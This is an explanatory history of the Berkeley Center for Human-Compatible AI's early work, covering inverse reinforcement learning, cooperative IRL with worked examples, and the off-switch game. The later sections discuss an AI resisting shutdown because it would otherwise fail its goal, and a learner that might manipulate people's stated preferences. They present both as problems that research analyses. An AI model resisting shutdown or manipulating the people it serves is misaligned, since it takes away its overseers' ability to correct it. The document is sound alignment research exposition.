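# What Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI published from 2016 to 2019, and how theory and experiment mixed in it

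## The centre, its people and the ideas its papers assume

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, with branches at Cornell University and the University of Michigan. It opened in August 2016 under the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and it works on how people can keep control of AI systems as they become more capable. Between 2016 and 2019 its members proved theorems about idealised robots, ran studies with human participants, trained neural networks and wrote essays and a book. This mixture appears to be a counterexample to a disputed account of the field's history, which divides early AI safety research into theory, meaning mathematics about idealised agents, and experiment, meaning work with actual machine learning systems. How good a counterexample it is depends on the content of the papers.

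### The launch, the people and the money

Most of the founding money came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years, as much to build a field as to get any particular result. It expected a well-funded centre at a major university to attract students and help establish safety research within mainstream machine learning. It also backed the centre because of Russell, co-author of the standard textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, whom it judged more focused on the risks of advanced AI than any comparably senior academic it knew of. Russell told Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, that earlier work was "already leading to some surprising new ideas" about safe systems, and that the next step was to find PhD students and postdocs.

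Seven other professors from very different fields joined as co-investigators or collaborators, and most of them describe their work on CHAI's *Our People* page. Pieter Abbeel of Berkeley had developed algorithms that let helicopters learn aerobatics from expert pilots. Anca Dragan, also of Berkeley, studies robots that work around and with people. Tom Griffiths, a psychologist then at Berkeley, compares human thinking with the optimal solution to the same problem. Two computer scientists joined from Cornell, Joseph Halpern and Bart Selman, who works on planning and automated reasoning. Two more professors joined from Michigan, Michael Wellman, who specializes in game theory and computational markets, and Satinder Singh Baveja, who works mainly on reinforcement learning. Karthika Mohan, who works on causal inference, joined as a postdoc in 2017. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who had been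 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older safety group in Berkeley, became the centre's first research scientist in March 2018, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*.

The grant write-up listed four topics that the centre might take up:

- value alignment, for example by inferring what people want from several sources such as text and video;
- value functions whose terms a machine can only partly observe or define, with "health" and "death" as examples;
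- the structure of human value systems, given that people have limited computing power and are inconsistent;
- conceptual questions, including what an ideal value system would look like, how to trade one person's interests against another's, and whether values stay stable over the long term.

Before anyone had published under the centre's name, its plan already covered several methods, including engineering for learning from video and philosophy for studying the properties of an ideal value system.

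Russell estimated that a fully funded centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. He had already raised roughly $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds work on AI risk, $280,000 from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust. He had spent most of this money or would soon commit it. Open Philanthropy recorded a forecast so that it could later check its judgement. It gave a 50% chance that, two years later, the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers would think the centre had a reasonably good reputation in the field.

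The centre spent $1.45 million in 2018 and $2.0 million in 2019. It therefore met the forecast's spending condition about a year late, and because the forecast required two conditions to hold, missing this one made it wrong. The centre also received some help through a separate charity, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI). Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration* (2017) describes a grant of $403,890 for contractors and part-time staff to assist the centre, because universities often find it hard to spend flexibly on such services. Adding the whole grant to the 2018 figure would still give only about $1.85 million. A later Open Philanthropy grant to BERI, of $705,000 over two years, included a year's support for machine learning researchers, who are needed for experiments but not for proving theorems. In 2021 Open Philanthropy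 renewed its support for the centre with $11,955,246 over five years.

The number of people involved grew more steadily than the funding. In *Progress Report*, Russell (2020) counted 9 faculty investigators, 18 affiliated faculty, about 30 graduate and postdoctoral researchers and a staff of 5. The annual workshop drew 30 participants in 2017, 50 in 2018 and 90 in 2019, and the guest list for the tenth, in 2026, had about 250 people (CHAI, *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop*, 2026). Russell also writes that the centre deliberately aimed most of its papers at the selective general conferences in AI, machine learning and robotics, because it wanted its way of posing the problem to become normal there rather than stay within a small safety community.

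### Rewards, plans and a four-room flat

Nearly all the technical papers start from the same few ideas, which a toy example can introduce. A flat has four rooms in a two-by-two grid, with the hall at the top left, the study at the top right, the laundry at the bottom left and the kitchen at the bottom right. A household robot starts in the hall with a cup that belongs in the kitchen. It can move across or down but not diagonally, so it must go through either the study, which has a white rug, or the laundry.

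A reward function defines the robot's goal by assigning a number to each state or action. Suppose the robot's task ends when it enters the kitchen. The reward might be 10 for entering the kitchen, −1 for entering the study (because of the rug) and 0 for entering any other square.

Add a few more ingredients and this becomes a Markov decision process (MDP), the usual model of step-by-step choice. *Showing versus Doing* (2026), the online version of a 2016 conference paper on teaching by demonstration, defines an MDP as a tuple ⟨S, A, T, R, γ⟩:

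- S is the set of states, here the four rooms.
- A is the set of actions available in each state.
- T is the transition function, which gives the next state for each state and action. It may be probabilistic, as it would be if the robot's wheels sometimes slipped.
- R is the reward function.
- γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the further off they are.

A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. The value of a state under a policy is the expected total discounted reward from that state onward, and the optimal value function V* gives the highest value that any policy achieves from each state. With γ = 0.9, the action values, or Q-values, in the hall are 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 for the route through the laundry and −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 for the route through the rug room. The best policy therefore goes through the laundry, and V*(hall) = 9.

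In reinforcement learning, the robot isn't given T and R in advance. It tries actions, collects rewards and adjusts its estimates. If it receives −1 and then 10 on a trip through the study, it shifts its estimate for the first move towards 8. After enough trips, both estimates settle and it stops crossing the rug. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network produces the estimates, because real problems have too many states for a table.

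So far the robot has always known which state it was in, but in a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) it has to act on a probability distribution over states, called its belief. Suppose there may be water on the laundry floor, that the robot cannot see it from the hall, and that rolling through it would reduce the route's value by 4. If the robot puts the probability of water at p, the laundry route is worth 9 − 4p on average, while the study route is worth 8 regardless. The robot should take the laundry route if p is below one quarter. If it could first listen for a drip, it would revise p before choosing. CHAI's founding model, the subject of the next section, applies this framework to an unusual unknown, what the person wants.

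### Working backwards from behaviour

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and produces behaviour, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with someone's behaviour and looks for the reward function that person was pursuing. In engineering, Rudolf Kalman was already recovering objectives from optimal behaviour in 1964, according to *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022). *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) credits Russell with introducing the IRL problem in 1998. In psychology, *Showing versus Doing* notes that researchers have used IRL to model theory of mind, the capacity to work out what other people believe or want from what they do. Both traditions were represented among the centre's founders, who included Russell and Griffiths.

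One difficulty with IRL is that many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. If the robot watches a person carry the cup across the flat and she goes through the laundry every time, a penalty of 1 for the rug would explain her choice, and so would a penalty of 5. A reward of zero everywhere would also explain it, since then no route is better than any other. Perfect behaviour shows which option someone ranks first, but very little about how strongly they prefer it. People also don't behave perfectly, and sometimes cross the rug because they are thinking about something else.

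The usual remedy for both troubles is to assume a noisily rational human, also called Boltzmann-rational after a formula in physics. Such a person picks better actions with exponentially higher probability:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value)

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) gives two versions of the formula. For a one-off choice, the value is the reward, and for a choice inside an MDP, it is the action value. The parameter β, which is zero or greater, measures how rational the person is. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and in the limit as β goes to infinity she always takes the best action.

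In the hall the two options are worth 9 and 8. With β = 1, the probability of the laundry route is e⁹ / (e⁹ + e⁸), which comes to 0.73. So a person who really does mind about the rug will still cross it about 27% of the time. Other values of β give these figures:

| β | Chance of the laundry route | Average loss against the best route |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.27 |
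| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |

With this model, the robot can use Bayes' rule to learn from what it sees. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) explains that the probability of a reward function given the behaviour is proportional to the probability of the behaviour given that reward function, times the prior. Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that the rug matters (−1) and that it does not (0). If it does not matter, both routes are worth 9 and the person takes each half the time. One walk through the laundry then raises the probability that the rug matters from 50% to 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.50), or 59%. Three walks raise it to 76%. If the robot has to act before it is sure, it can plan with the average of the reward functions it still considers possible, so after one walk it would treat the rug as worth −0.59. Ramachandran and Amir proved in 2007 that this average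 minimises the expected loss.

The calculation depends on β, and a robot that assumes the wrong value can make large errors. Suppose the person cares about the rug, has a true β of 1, and happens to cross it the one time the robot is watching. If the robot assumes β = 1, its confidence that the rug matters falls from 50% to 35%, but if it assumes β = 3, it treats the lapse as a deliberate choice and its confidence falls to 9%. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* found more generally, by experiment and by proof, that overestimating β does particular harm and that estimating it from the person's behaviour helps. However, a person with β = 1 and a rug penalty of 1 behaves in the hall exactly like one with β = 0.5 and a penalty of 2. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that nobody can determine β without some task for which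 the reward is already known.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, by three CHAI researchers (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020), gives a reason to choose this formula over others that make good actions more likely. If we know only how far a person's choices fall short of the best on average (the last column of the table), many probability distributions fit that fact. The one with the highest entropy adds no further assumption about her. This is the Boltzmann distribution, with exactly one β for each size of shortfall. That is a good argument for using the formula as a default when we know nothing else about a person, but it isn't evidence that people actually choose this way.

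*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) observes that marketing research commonly uses a different model, in which a person's valuations vary at random and she chooses whichever option she values most at that moment. It also calls for richer models of limited rationality. Systematic errors are a more serious problem. If someone dislikes dirtying the rug but walks over it nine times in ten out of habit, no β fits her behaviour, because the formula never gives the worse option more than an even chance. A robot that relied on it would conclude that she likes crossing the rug. *Human irrationality* (2021) models several such errors, including loss aversion and a taste for immediate reward. How often they spoil the inference in practice is unclear, since the 2022 work on rationality levels also found that a noisily rational model with a learned β can stand in for many known biases.

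Even so, researchers still model humans as noisily rational, and no longer only in toy problems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, people choose which of two answers they prefer, and a reward function is fitted to their choices. The survey of that field shows that the usual model of these comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model, is the Boltzmann formula with β fixed at 1. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still calls Boltzmann rationality the standard model of human decision-making and cites Jeon, Milli and Dragan for it. It proposes letting β vary from one comparison to the next, according to how reliable the person's choice is likely to be.

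### Three kinds of work

The example of the flat also helps distinguish the kinds of research that CHAI's members published. Formal work has a definition, a mathematical model or a theorem as its main result. An example would be a proof that a robot unsure about the rug does better to ask before moving. Empirical work gets its main result from running a system or observing people. Conceptual work argues mainly in prose rather than through a theorem or an experiment. An example would be an essay arguing that no designer could ever list every rug in every flat.

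Many papers contain more than one of these, and Russell's report describes two of the centre's papers as studying their problem "both theoretically and empirically". The label in such cases depends on the main result, and choosing it takes some judgement.

"Empirical" also covers experiments whose evidence varies greatly in strength. A researcher might program the four rooms and a simulated person who follows the Boltzmann formula, then check that the robot infers the right penalty. Or she might ask twenty volunteers to carry cups, or train a neural network on video of real kitchens. The small simulation can expose a mistake in the algorithm, but it cannot show that the theory is wrong about people, because the researcher programmed the simulated person to behave as the theory assumes.

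## 2016: value alignment defined as a cooperative game

CHAI's members built much of their later work on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a model slightly older than the centre. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a Berkeley PhD student, and his three advisers, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, posted a preprint on it in June 2016. CHAI's launch announcement, *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (2016), is dated 29 August, about two months later. The CIRL paper lists the centre among its supporters and appeared that December at NIPS (now NeurIPS), one of the main machine learning conferences.

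"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" offered CIRL as a formal definition of the value alignment problem, which is how to make a machine act to bring about what people value. It took up the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning about machines whose built-in purpose is not quite the one we want. CIRL addresses this by leaving out the specific purpose and letting the machine learn it while it works.

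### The game

A CIRL game is a tuple ⟨S, {A_H, A_R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩. Most of it comes from the ordinary MDP, and the four-room flat can supply the examples:

- S is the set of world states, which both players see, such as where the robot and the cup are.
- A_H and A_R are the actions open to the human and to the robot.
- T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions.
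- Θ is the set of things the human might want. Each member θ is one possibility, for example a particular penalty for crossing the rug.
- R is the reward function. It turns a state, a pair of actions and a θ into a single number, and both players receive that number.
- P₀ is the probability distribution over starting states and over θ. Both players know it, and it serves as the robot's prior belief about what the human wants.
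- γ is the discount factor.

At the start, the human sees θ and the robot does not. From then on, both see the state and each other's actions. The human can choose her actions using θ and the history of the game so far, while the robot can use only the history. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, and the best pair maximizes the expected total of discounted reward.

A robot that uses ordinary IRL pursues the reward function it infers as its own. In an interview about the paper (Filan, 2021), Hadfield-Menell gave an example of how this goes wrong. A robot watches a person get up, wash her face and fetch a coffee. If it adopts the reward it has inferred, it washes its own face and tries to drink coffee. In a CIRL game the reward depends on the person having coffee, so the robot makes the coffee while she washes.

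Hadfield-Menell called that a minor repair. He cared more about another assumption of IRL, that people behave as if nobody were watching. In CIRL the two players share one reward, so the human gains whenever the robot understands her better, which gives her a reason to teach it. The robot has a reason to keep learning because its reward depends on the true θ, not its current estimate. A robot that adopted its estimate as its objective would have no reason to seek more evidence. In CIRL the robot's objective stays the same and only its belief about θ changes.

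*AssistanceZero* (2025), which presents a method for solving large games of this type, also credits a forerunner of CIRL, the 2014 work by Fern and colleagues on "hidden-goal MDPs", where an assistant must work out what its user is trying to do. CIRL added a human who can plan around the robot's learning. In models that treat her only as part of the robot's environment, her behaviour depends on her goal and the state of the world, and she never acts just to inform the robot.

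### From two players to one planner

Planning becomes very hard when two players know different things. In the general model for such problems, the decentralised POMDP, each player may have to track the other's beliefs, including those about her own beliefs. The known algorithms can take doubly exponential time. "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" showed that CIRL is easier to solve than the general model because it contains only one private fact, θ, which never changes.

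"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" uses an idea from control theory, an imaginary coordinator who sees everything that both players see but does not see θ. Before each move, the coordinator gives each player a decision rule, which assigns an action to every piece of private information the player might have. The robot has no private information, so its rule is just an action. The human's rule is a list with one action for each possible θ.

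*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with two cooks, a human and a robot. The human wants either a sandwich (two units of bread and one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes), and she can't tell the robot which. At each step, each player prepares one unit of an ingredient or does nothing. The coordinator might instruct the human to prepare bread if she wants a sandwich and tomatoes if she wants soup, and the robot to prepare bread in either case. If she then prepares bread, the robot knows she wants a sandwich, even though both recipes need bread.

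The coordinator is a single decision-maker with an ordinary POMDP to solve:

1. The hidden state is the pair (s, θ), so there are |S| × |Θ| of them.
2. An action is a pair, made up of a decision rule for the human and an action for the robot.
3. The observation is the human's action, which the coordinator uses to update its belief about θ.
4. The reward is the one that the players share.

The coordinator can issue instructions that reproduce any pair of policies the players might follow. Conversely, the coordinator uses only information that both players have, so each player can work out the instructions and carry out their own part. The best plan for the coordinator therefore gives the best pair of policies, and the players can follow it without a coordinator.

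The same argument shows why the robot needs to remember so little. In any POMDP, the current belief is a sufficient statistic, meaning it contains everything about the past that matters for choosing well. The coordinator and the robot see the same things, so they hold the same belief about θ. Therefore, some optimal robot policy uses only the current state and this belief, and some optimal human policy uses only those two things and θ.

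One of the four reviewers whose reports NIPS (2016) published thought the proof of this theorem was "either wrong or not clear enough", objecting that a robot cannot imitate a coordinator whose actions include a rule for the human. The fuller proof in Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), answers this objection by having the robot run through the coordinator's reasoning and then perform only the robot's share.

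The reduction greatly increases the number of actions. A decision rule picks one of |A_H| actions for each θ, so there are |A_H|^|Θ| possible rules. The coordinator can pair each rule with any of the robot's |A_R| actions, which gives it |A_H|^|Θ| × |A_R| actions in total. In the kitchen, each cook has four options and there are two recipes, so the coordinator has 4² × 4 = 64 actions. With ten recipes it would have 4¹⁰ × 4, or about 4.2 million. Malik and colleagues point out that exact POMDP algorithms take time exponential in the number of actions, so the 2016 method could solve only very small games. Their 2018 algorithm removed the exponential factor, and *AssistanceZero* uses approximation to handle about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Researchers still start from the reduction. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) restates it before looking for strategies that a robot can compute as it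 goes along, and its method is exact for a class of problems in which one step is enough to determine what the human wants.

### Paperclips and staples

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" compares its model with ordinary IRL using a simpler version called apprenticeship CIRL. In the learning phase, the human acts and the robot watches. In the deployment phase, the robot acts alone. Because the robot gets no more evidence about θ during deployment, a result of Ramachandran and Amir applies, and the robot's best policy is to maximise reward under the average θ in its belief.

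Much research on learning from demonstration had assumed that the human acts as an expert, meaning that on her turn she does whatever earns the most reward at once. The authors proved that this can be a mistake. Write π^E for the expert's policy and br(π) for the best response to a policy π. There are games in which

br(br(π^E)) ≠ π^E

If the robot responds as well as possible to a human who acts as an expert, the human may then do better by not acting as one. One example is enough to prove this, and the paper gives one about office supplies.

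The human and the robot each get one turn to make paperclips and staples. A number θ between 0 and 1 measures how much the human values paperclips relative to staples, and p paperclips and q staples are worth θp + (1 − θ)q. She can make two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The robot can make 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips. Before it sees her choice, the robot considers every value of θ equally likely.

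An expert with θ below 0.5 makes two staples, and one with θ above 0.5 makes two paperclips. She would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. Suppose the robot expects this and sees two staples. Its belief about θ is now uniform between 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25. At that average, 90 staples are worth 67.5 and 50 of each are worth 50, so it makes 90 staples. By the same reasoning, it makes 90 paperclips if it sees two paperclips, and 50 of each if it sees one of each.

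A human with θ = 0.49 who knows how the robot will respond should make the mixed bundle, even though it is worth 1 to her and two staples are worth 1.02. If she makes two staples, the robot makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes the mixed bundle, the robot makes 50 paperclips and 50 staples, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

She is effectively choosing between final totals of 92 staples, 92 paperclips, or 51 of each. The mixed bundle is best when 51 is at least as much as both 92(1 − θ) and 92θ, which holds for θ between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.446 and 0.554.

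| θ | What looks best in isolation | Total after that choice | Total after the mixed bundle | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | two staples | 55.2 | 51 | two staples |
| 0.45 | two staples | 50.6 | 51 | one of each |
| 0.49 | two staples | 46.9 | 51 | one of each |
| 0.55 | two paperclips | 50.6 | 51 | one of each |
| 0.60 | two paperclips | 55.2 | 51 | two paperclips |

The new arrangement is stable. Once the robot knows that she makes two staples only when θ is below 41/92, its average estimate of θ after seeing two staples falls from 0.25 to about 0.22, and it still makes 90 staples.

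The example shows that teaching can beat expert behaviour, though only slightly here. About 11% of the possible values of θ fall in the range where she should mix, and averaged over all values of θ, the expected total rises only from 69 to about 69.3. A NIPS reviewer asked whether the effect arises only because the two players can make different things, and in this example it does. If the robot could make only the same three bundles as the human, it could copy her, and she would have no reason to make anything other than the bundle she likes best.

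### Teaching a robot on a grid

The paper's experiment is a small simulation in which the human and the robot have the same moves. Each of several centres on a grid produces a feature whose strength depends on the distance from that centre. The reward of a square is a weighted sum of the features, and θ is the list of weights, each drawn at random between −1 and 1. In the first half of the game, the human moves from the middle of the map while the robot watches. The robot then starts from a random square and acts alone. Copying the human's path is no longer enough, because the robot may start somewhere she never went.

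No people took part. The authors programmed two kinds of demonstrator. The expert heads for the most rewarding place and stays there. The teacher follows an approximate best response to the robot, choosing the path τ that maximises

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) is the total of each feature along the path, and φ_θ is the total the robot would expect to see, on average, from someone with the true weights. The number η sets how much weight the teacher gives to matching those totals relative to collecting reward. The robot used maximum-entropy IRL, an existing algorithm that infers a reward by matching feature totals, so it can learn a good deal about the whole map from a path with representative totals. In the paper's example, the map has two good areas. The expert goes to the better one, so the robot learns little beyond that area's location, while the teacher visits both.

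The authors ran both demonstrators with 3 features and with 10, on 500 random sets of weights in each case. Their main measure was regret, the reward that the robot loses by acting on its inferred weights and not the true ones. They also measured how far the inferred reward and the true one differ in the paths they predict, and the distance between the two sets of rewards. The thesis gives the averages, and lower is better for all of them:

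| Features | Demonstrator | Regret | Difference in predicted paths | Distance between rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | expert | 11.3 | 5.53 | 9.7 |
| 3 | teacher | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 10 | expert | 16.1 | 6.2 | 15.3 |
| 10 | teacher | 4.3 | 2.4 | 13.3 |

The teacher removed 98% of the regret with 3 features and 73% with 10. All the differences were statistically significant (p < 0.0001). With 10 features, the inferred rewards stayed far from the true ones even after teaching, but the robot acted much better. It had apparently learned the parts of the reward that matter for choosing where to go.

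A follow-up varied how rational the robot assumes the human to be, the parameter that the previous section called β. The teacher did best at a middle value. If the robot assumes that she acts at random, it learns nothing from her. If it assumes that she is perfectly rational, many different rewards predict the same path, and she cannot signal which one is hers.

The simulation measures how much teaching helps, which the proof does not. The theorem guarantees only that some game exists in which teaching helps, and in the office-supplies game it helps very little on average. On the grid the benefit is large, and it does not depend on the players having different abilities. But the simulated teacher knows exactly which algorithm the robot is running, which few real people would. Another reviewer wondered whether the expert did badly because it could show only one path, and the experiment had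 no condition with several. A third said it was important to have real experimental results, which the centre's members later collected in studies with human participants. The CIRL paper is formal work whose main result consists of a definition and some theorems, supported by a small simulation.

### Objections to the assumptions

Two of the NIPS reviewers found the theorems fairly straightforward, and one of them thought the paper's value depended mainly on how realistic its model was. Later debate has mostly been about the model's realism.

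The model has only one human. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) places CIRL in a family of approaches that assume, among other things, that a system aligned with one person should satisfy her preferences as fully as possible. That leaves open whose preferences count when people disagree. Russell had pointed out in 2020 that the two players can also stand for the human race and its machines, "each construed monolithically", but he acknowledged that having many humans and many machines brings further complications, which the centre took up separately. Treating humanity as one player helps in thinking about control, but it assumes that people's disagreements have been settled.

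The human's preferences also never change, and she knows them completely from the start. When Filan asked how realistic this was, Hadfield-Menell said it depends on what θ stands for. If it is something like a person's welfare in the moral philosopher's sense, it may well be constant, but she can hardly know it in full, and its connection with her behaviour could be very complicated. If θ is what she wants from day to day, she knows it, but it changes. So neither reading fits both assumptions. He pointed to a later model from the centre in which people have to discover their own tastes. For example, when a visitor from a society without tea or coffee first chooses between them, her choice is weak evidence of which she prefers. Some behaviour is hard to reconcile with any reading of θ. The forum post *learning meta preferences* mentions people who put off tasks they would prefer to get on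 with, and people with prejudices they do not want to have.

However, assuming that preferences are fixed also protects against manipulation. Armstrong (2016), in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, worried that a CIRL system able to predict people might push them into confirming whichever reward was easiest to maximise. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that a standard Bayesian learner has no incentive to do this, because it assumes that the preferences existed before it acted and that its actions cannot change them.

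Another commenter gave an example in which the machine assigns a 40% probability to a person liking heroin. A dose is worth 5 to her if she likes it and −5 if she doesn't. The machine also expects her to report her taste correctly 80% of the time, whether or not she has had any. A dose is then worth −1 on average and gives the machine no extra information, so it does not administer one. Armstrong replied that a machine which assumes people are perfectly rational can still go badly wrong. If someone at gunpoint says that she is happy, it will conclude that she enjoys being threatened. By the end of the exchange, the concern was the machine's model of the human rather than its motives, and Christiano agreed that specifying such a model is very difficult.

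In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell (2026), relax the assumption only in part. They let the human's preferences differ in every round and do without a prior, although their assistant sees the reward after each round. The whole sequence of preferences is fixed before play begins, so the assistant still cannot influence it. Over many rounds, their algorithms earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists believe is false. This limit comes from the difficulty of finding good pairs of policies, not from changing preferences, and it would apply even if a single planner chose for both players.

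One reviewer found it strange that both players should know the prior, the distribution from which the human's own preferences are drawn, and suggested reading it as the robot's initial belief. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that a company could estimate a prior from data about its users, while someone studying worst cases should make it as broad as possible. He worried more about possibilities the prior leaves out.

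In the flat, with β = 1, each walk through the laundry multiplies the odds that the rug matters by about 1.46, so a robot whose prior odds were too low by a factor of two would catch up after two walks. But a robot that gave zero probability to the rug mattering would never learn that it does. Hadfield-Menell's own example was Facebook, which measured how much people engaged with the site but not how much they regretted it. Russell also accepts that a machine with a misspecified prior could become wrongly certain of what people want.

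The most criticized assumption is that the human plays optimally. The reduction to a POMDP finds the best robot policy for a perfectly rational partner. Malik and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and relax it so that the human may, for instance, be noisily rational. Discussions at MIRI produced a simple example in which the human's failure to play optimally is more than noise. A person wants to solve a puzzle but can't without a hint, which the robot could give at a small penalty. The robot assumes that she plays optimally and so needs no hint. When she gives up, it infers that she didn't want to solve the puzzle and doesn't give her the hint.

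A commenter on Armstrong's post who had talked to Hadfield-Menell reported that he and his co-authors knew about this problem and planned to have the robot consider hypotheses about the person's psychology and her reward together. Another commenter doubted that this could fully succeed, because someone who likes apples and someone who irrationally acts as if she likes them may behave identically however long the robot watches. With a better model of the person, the robot can correct for mistakes whose form is known, but it cannot always tell from observation alone which behaviour is a mistake.

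Even two ideal players need to settle on the same pair of policies. Hadfield-Menell proved in his thesis that a CIRL game can have pairs of policies that are best responses to each other but earn less than some other pair. A game can also have several optimal pairs in which the robot interprets the same action in opposite ways. Filan raised the extreme case, in which the human types out her whole reward function and leaves the rest to the robot. Hadfield-Menell replied that such codes carry a lot of information but are brittle. If the robot decodes them wrongly, it may do arbitrarily badly, and a small error could even make it minimise what she wants. Plain imitation conveys less information, but its failures are less severe because it relies only on people roughly doing what they like.

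The 2016 paper already acknowledged that nobody can program a human to follow her half of a joint plan, and it left coordination for future research. By 2021 Hadfield-Menell described assistance games as "first and foremost" a tool for analysis. He did not think that building current systems as solutions to such games would meaningfully reduce the risk of catastrophe, because the available Bayesian inference methods could not track uncertainty about goals in a system powerful enough to be dangerous.

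## 2016–2017: when a machine lets itself be switched off, and when it should obey

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues soon followed the CIRL paper with *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which used the same model to analyse when a robot that serves a person will let her turn it off. Russell argued that a machine with almost any fixed goal does better by staying on, because, as he put it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. He was responding to some people's claim that no machine would resist shutdown unless someone programmed it to protect itself.

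In 2015, Nate Soares of MIRI and colleagues introduced the term corrigibility for a machine's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. They tried to produce it by adding terms to the machine's goal, but at best this made the machine indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors instead made the machine uncertain about its goal.

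### Three choices and a reply

In the off-switch game, the robot is considering one action, such as throwing out a box of old papers. The action is worth U to the human. She knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three choices:

- It can act at once, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields 0.

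As in any CIRL game, both players receive the same payoff.

A rational human lets the robot go ahead when U is positive and switches it off when U is negative. Waiting therefore yields max(U, 0). Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0, and the same must hold on average:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better of the other two choices. So waiting is never worse, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with the standard theorem in decision theory that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. The human's reply gives the robot information about the sign of U.

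Suppose the robot considers every value of U between −40 and 60 equally likely. Acting at once is worth 10 on average. If the robot waits, the human allows the action when U is positive, which has a 60% chance of being the case and gives an average payoff of 30. Otherwise she switches the robot off and the payoff is 0. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. This is 8 more than acting at once because she prevents the harmful actions, which have a 40% chance and would do 20 worth of harm on average.

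The argument holds only if the human's reply is correlated with U. If lightning were equally likely to shut the robot down whether the action was good or bad, waiting would yield only some fraction of E[U], which can never beat the better of acting and switching off. "The Off-Switch Game" identifies the same pattern in the 2015 result, where indifference was the best anyone could achieve.

### People who make the wrong choice

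Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whatever the value of U. She allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. In the example, waiting is worth

0.6 × 30 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 18 − 26e

Waiting is worth less than acting at once, which is worth 10, when e exceeds 8/26, or about 31%. This threshold depends on how uncertain the robot is. If the robot considered only values between −10 and 30, acting at once would still be worth 10, but waiting would be worth 11.25 − 12.5e, so the threshold would fall to 10%.

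| Chance of human error | Waiting, U from −40 to 60 | Waiting, U from −10 to 30 | Acting at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.0 | 11.3 | 10 |
| 5% | 16.7 | 10.6 | 10 |
| 10% | 15.4 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 20% | 12.8 | 8.8 | 10 |
| 31% | 9.9 | 7.4 | 10 |

A robot that is certain U is 10 gets 10 × (1 − e) by waiting, where e is the chance that the human errs, so even a 1% chance of error gives it a reason not to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, in general, when a robot is certain of the human's preferences, waiting is optimal only if she is perfectly rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) uses a different model and also concludes that a robot will defer to a human of limited rationality only if it is uncertain.

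The 2016 paper does not use a fixed error rate. Its human is noisily rational, so she makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. With β defined as before, larger for a more rational person, she lets the robot go ahead with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βU))

The robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from waiting, compared with the better of the other two choices, is then

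σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(override)

Here π′ is the slope of π, which measures how strongly her reply depends on the value of the action. She overrides the robot when she reverses its best guess, for example by switching it off when μ is positive. The first term is the gain from her overrides depending on the action's value, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is the loss that overrides would cause if they were unrelated to that value.

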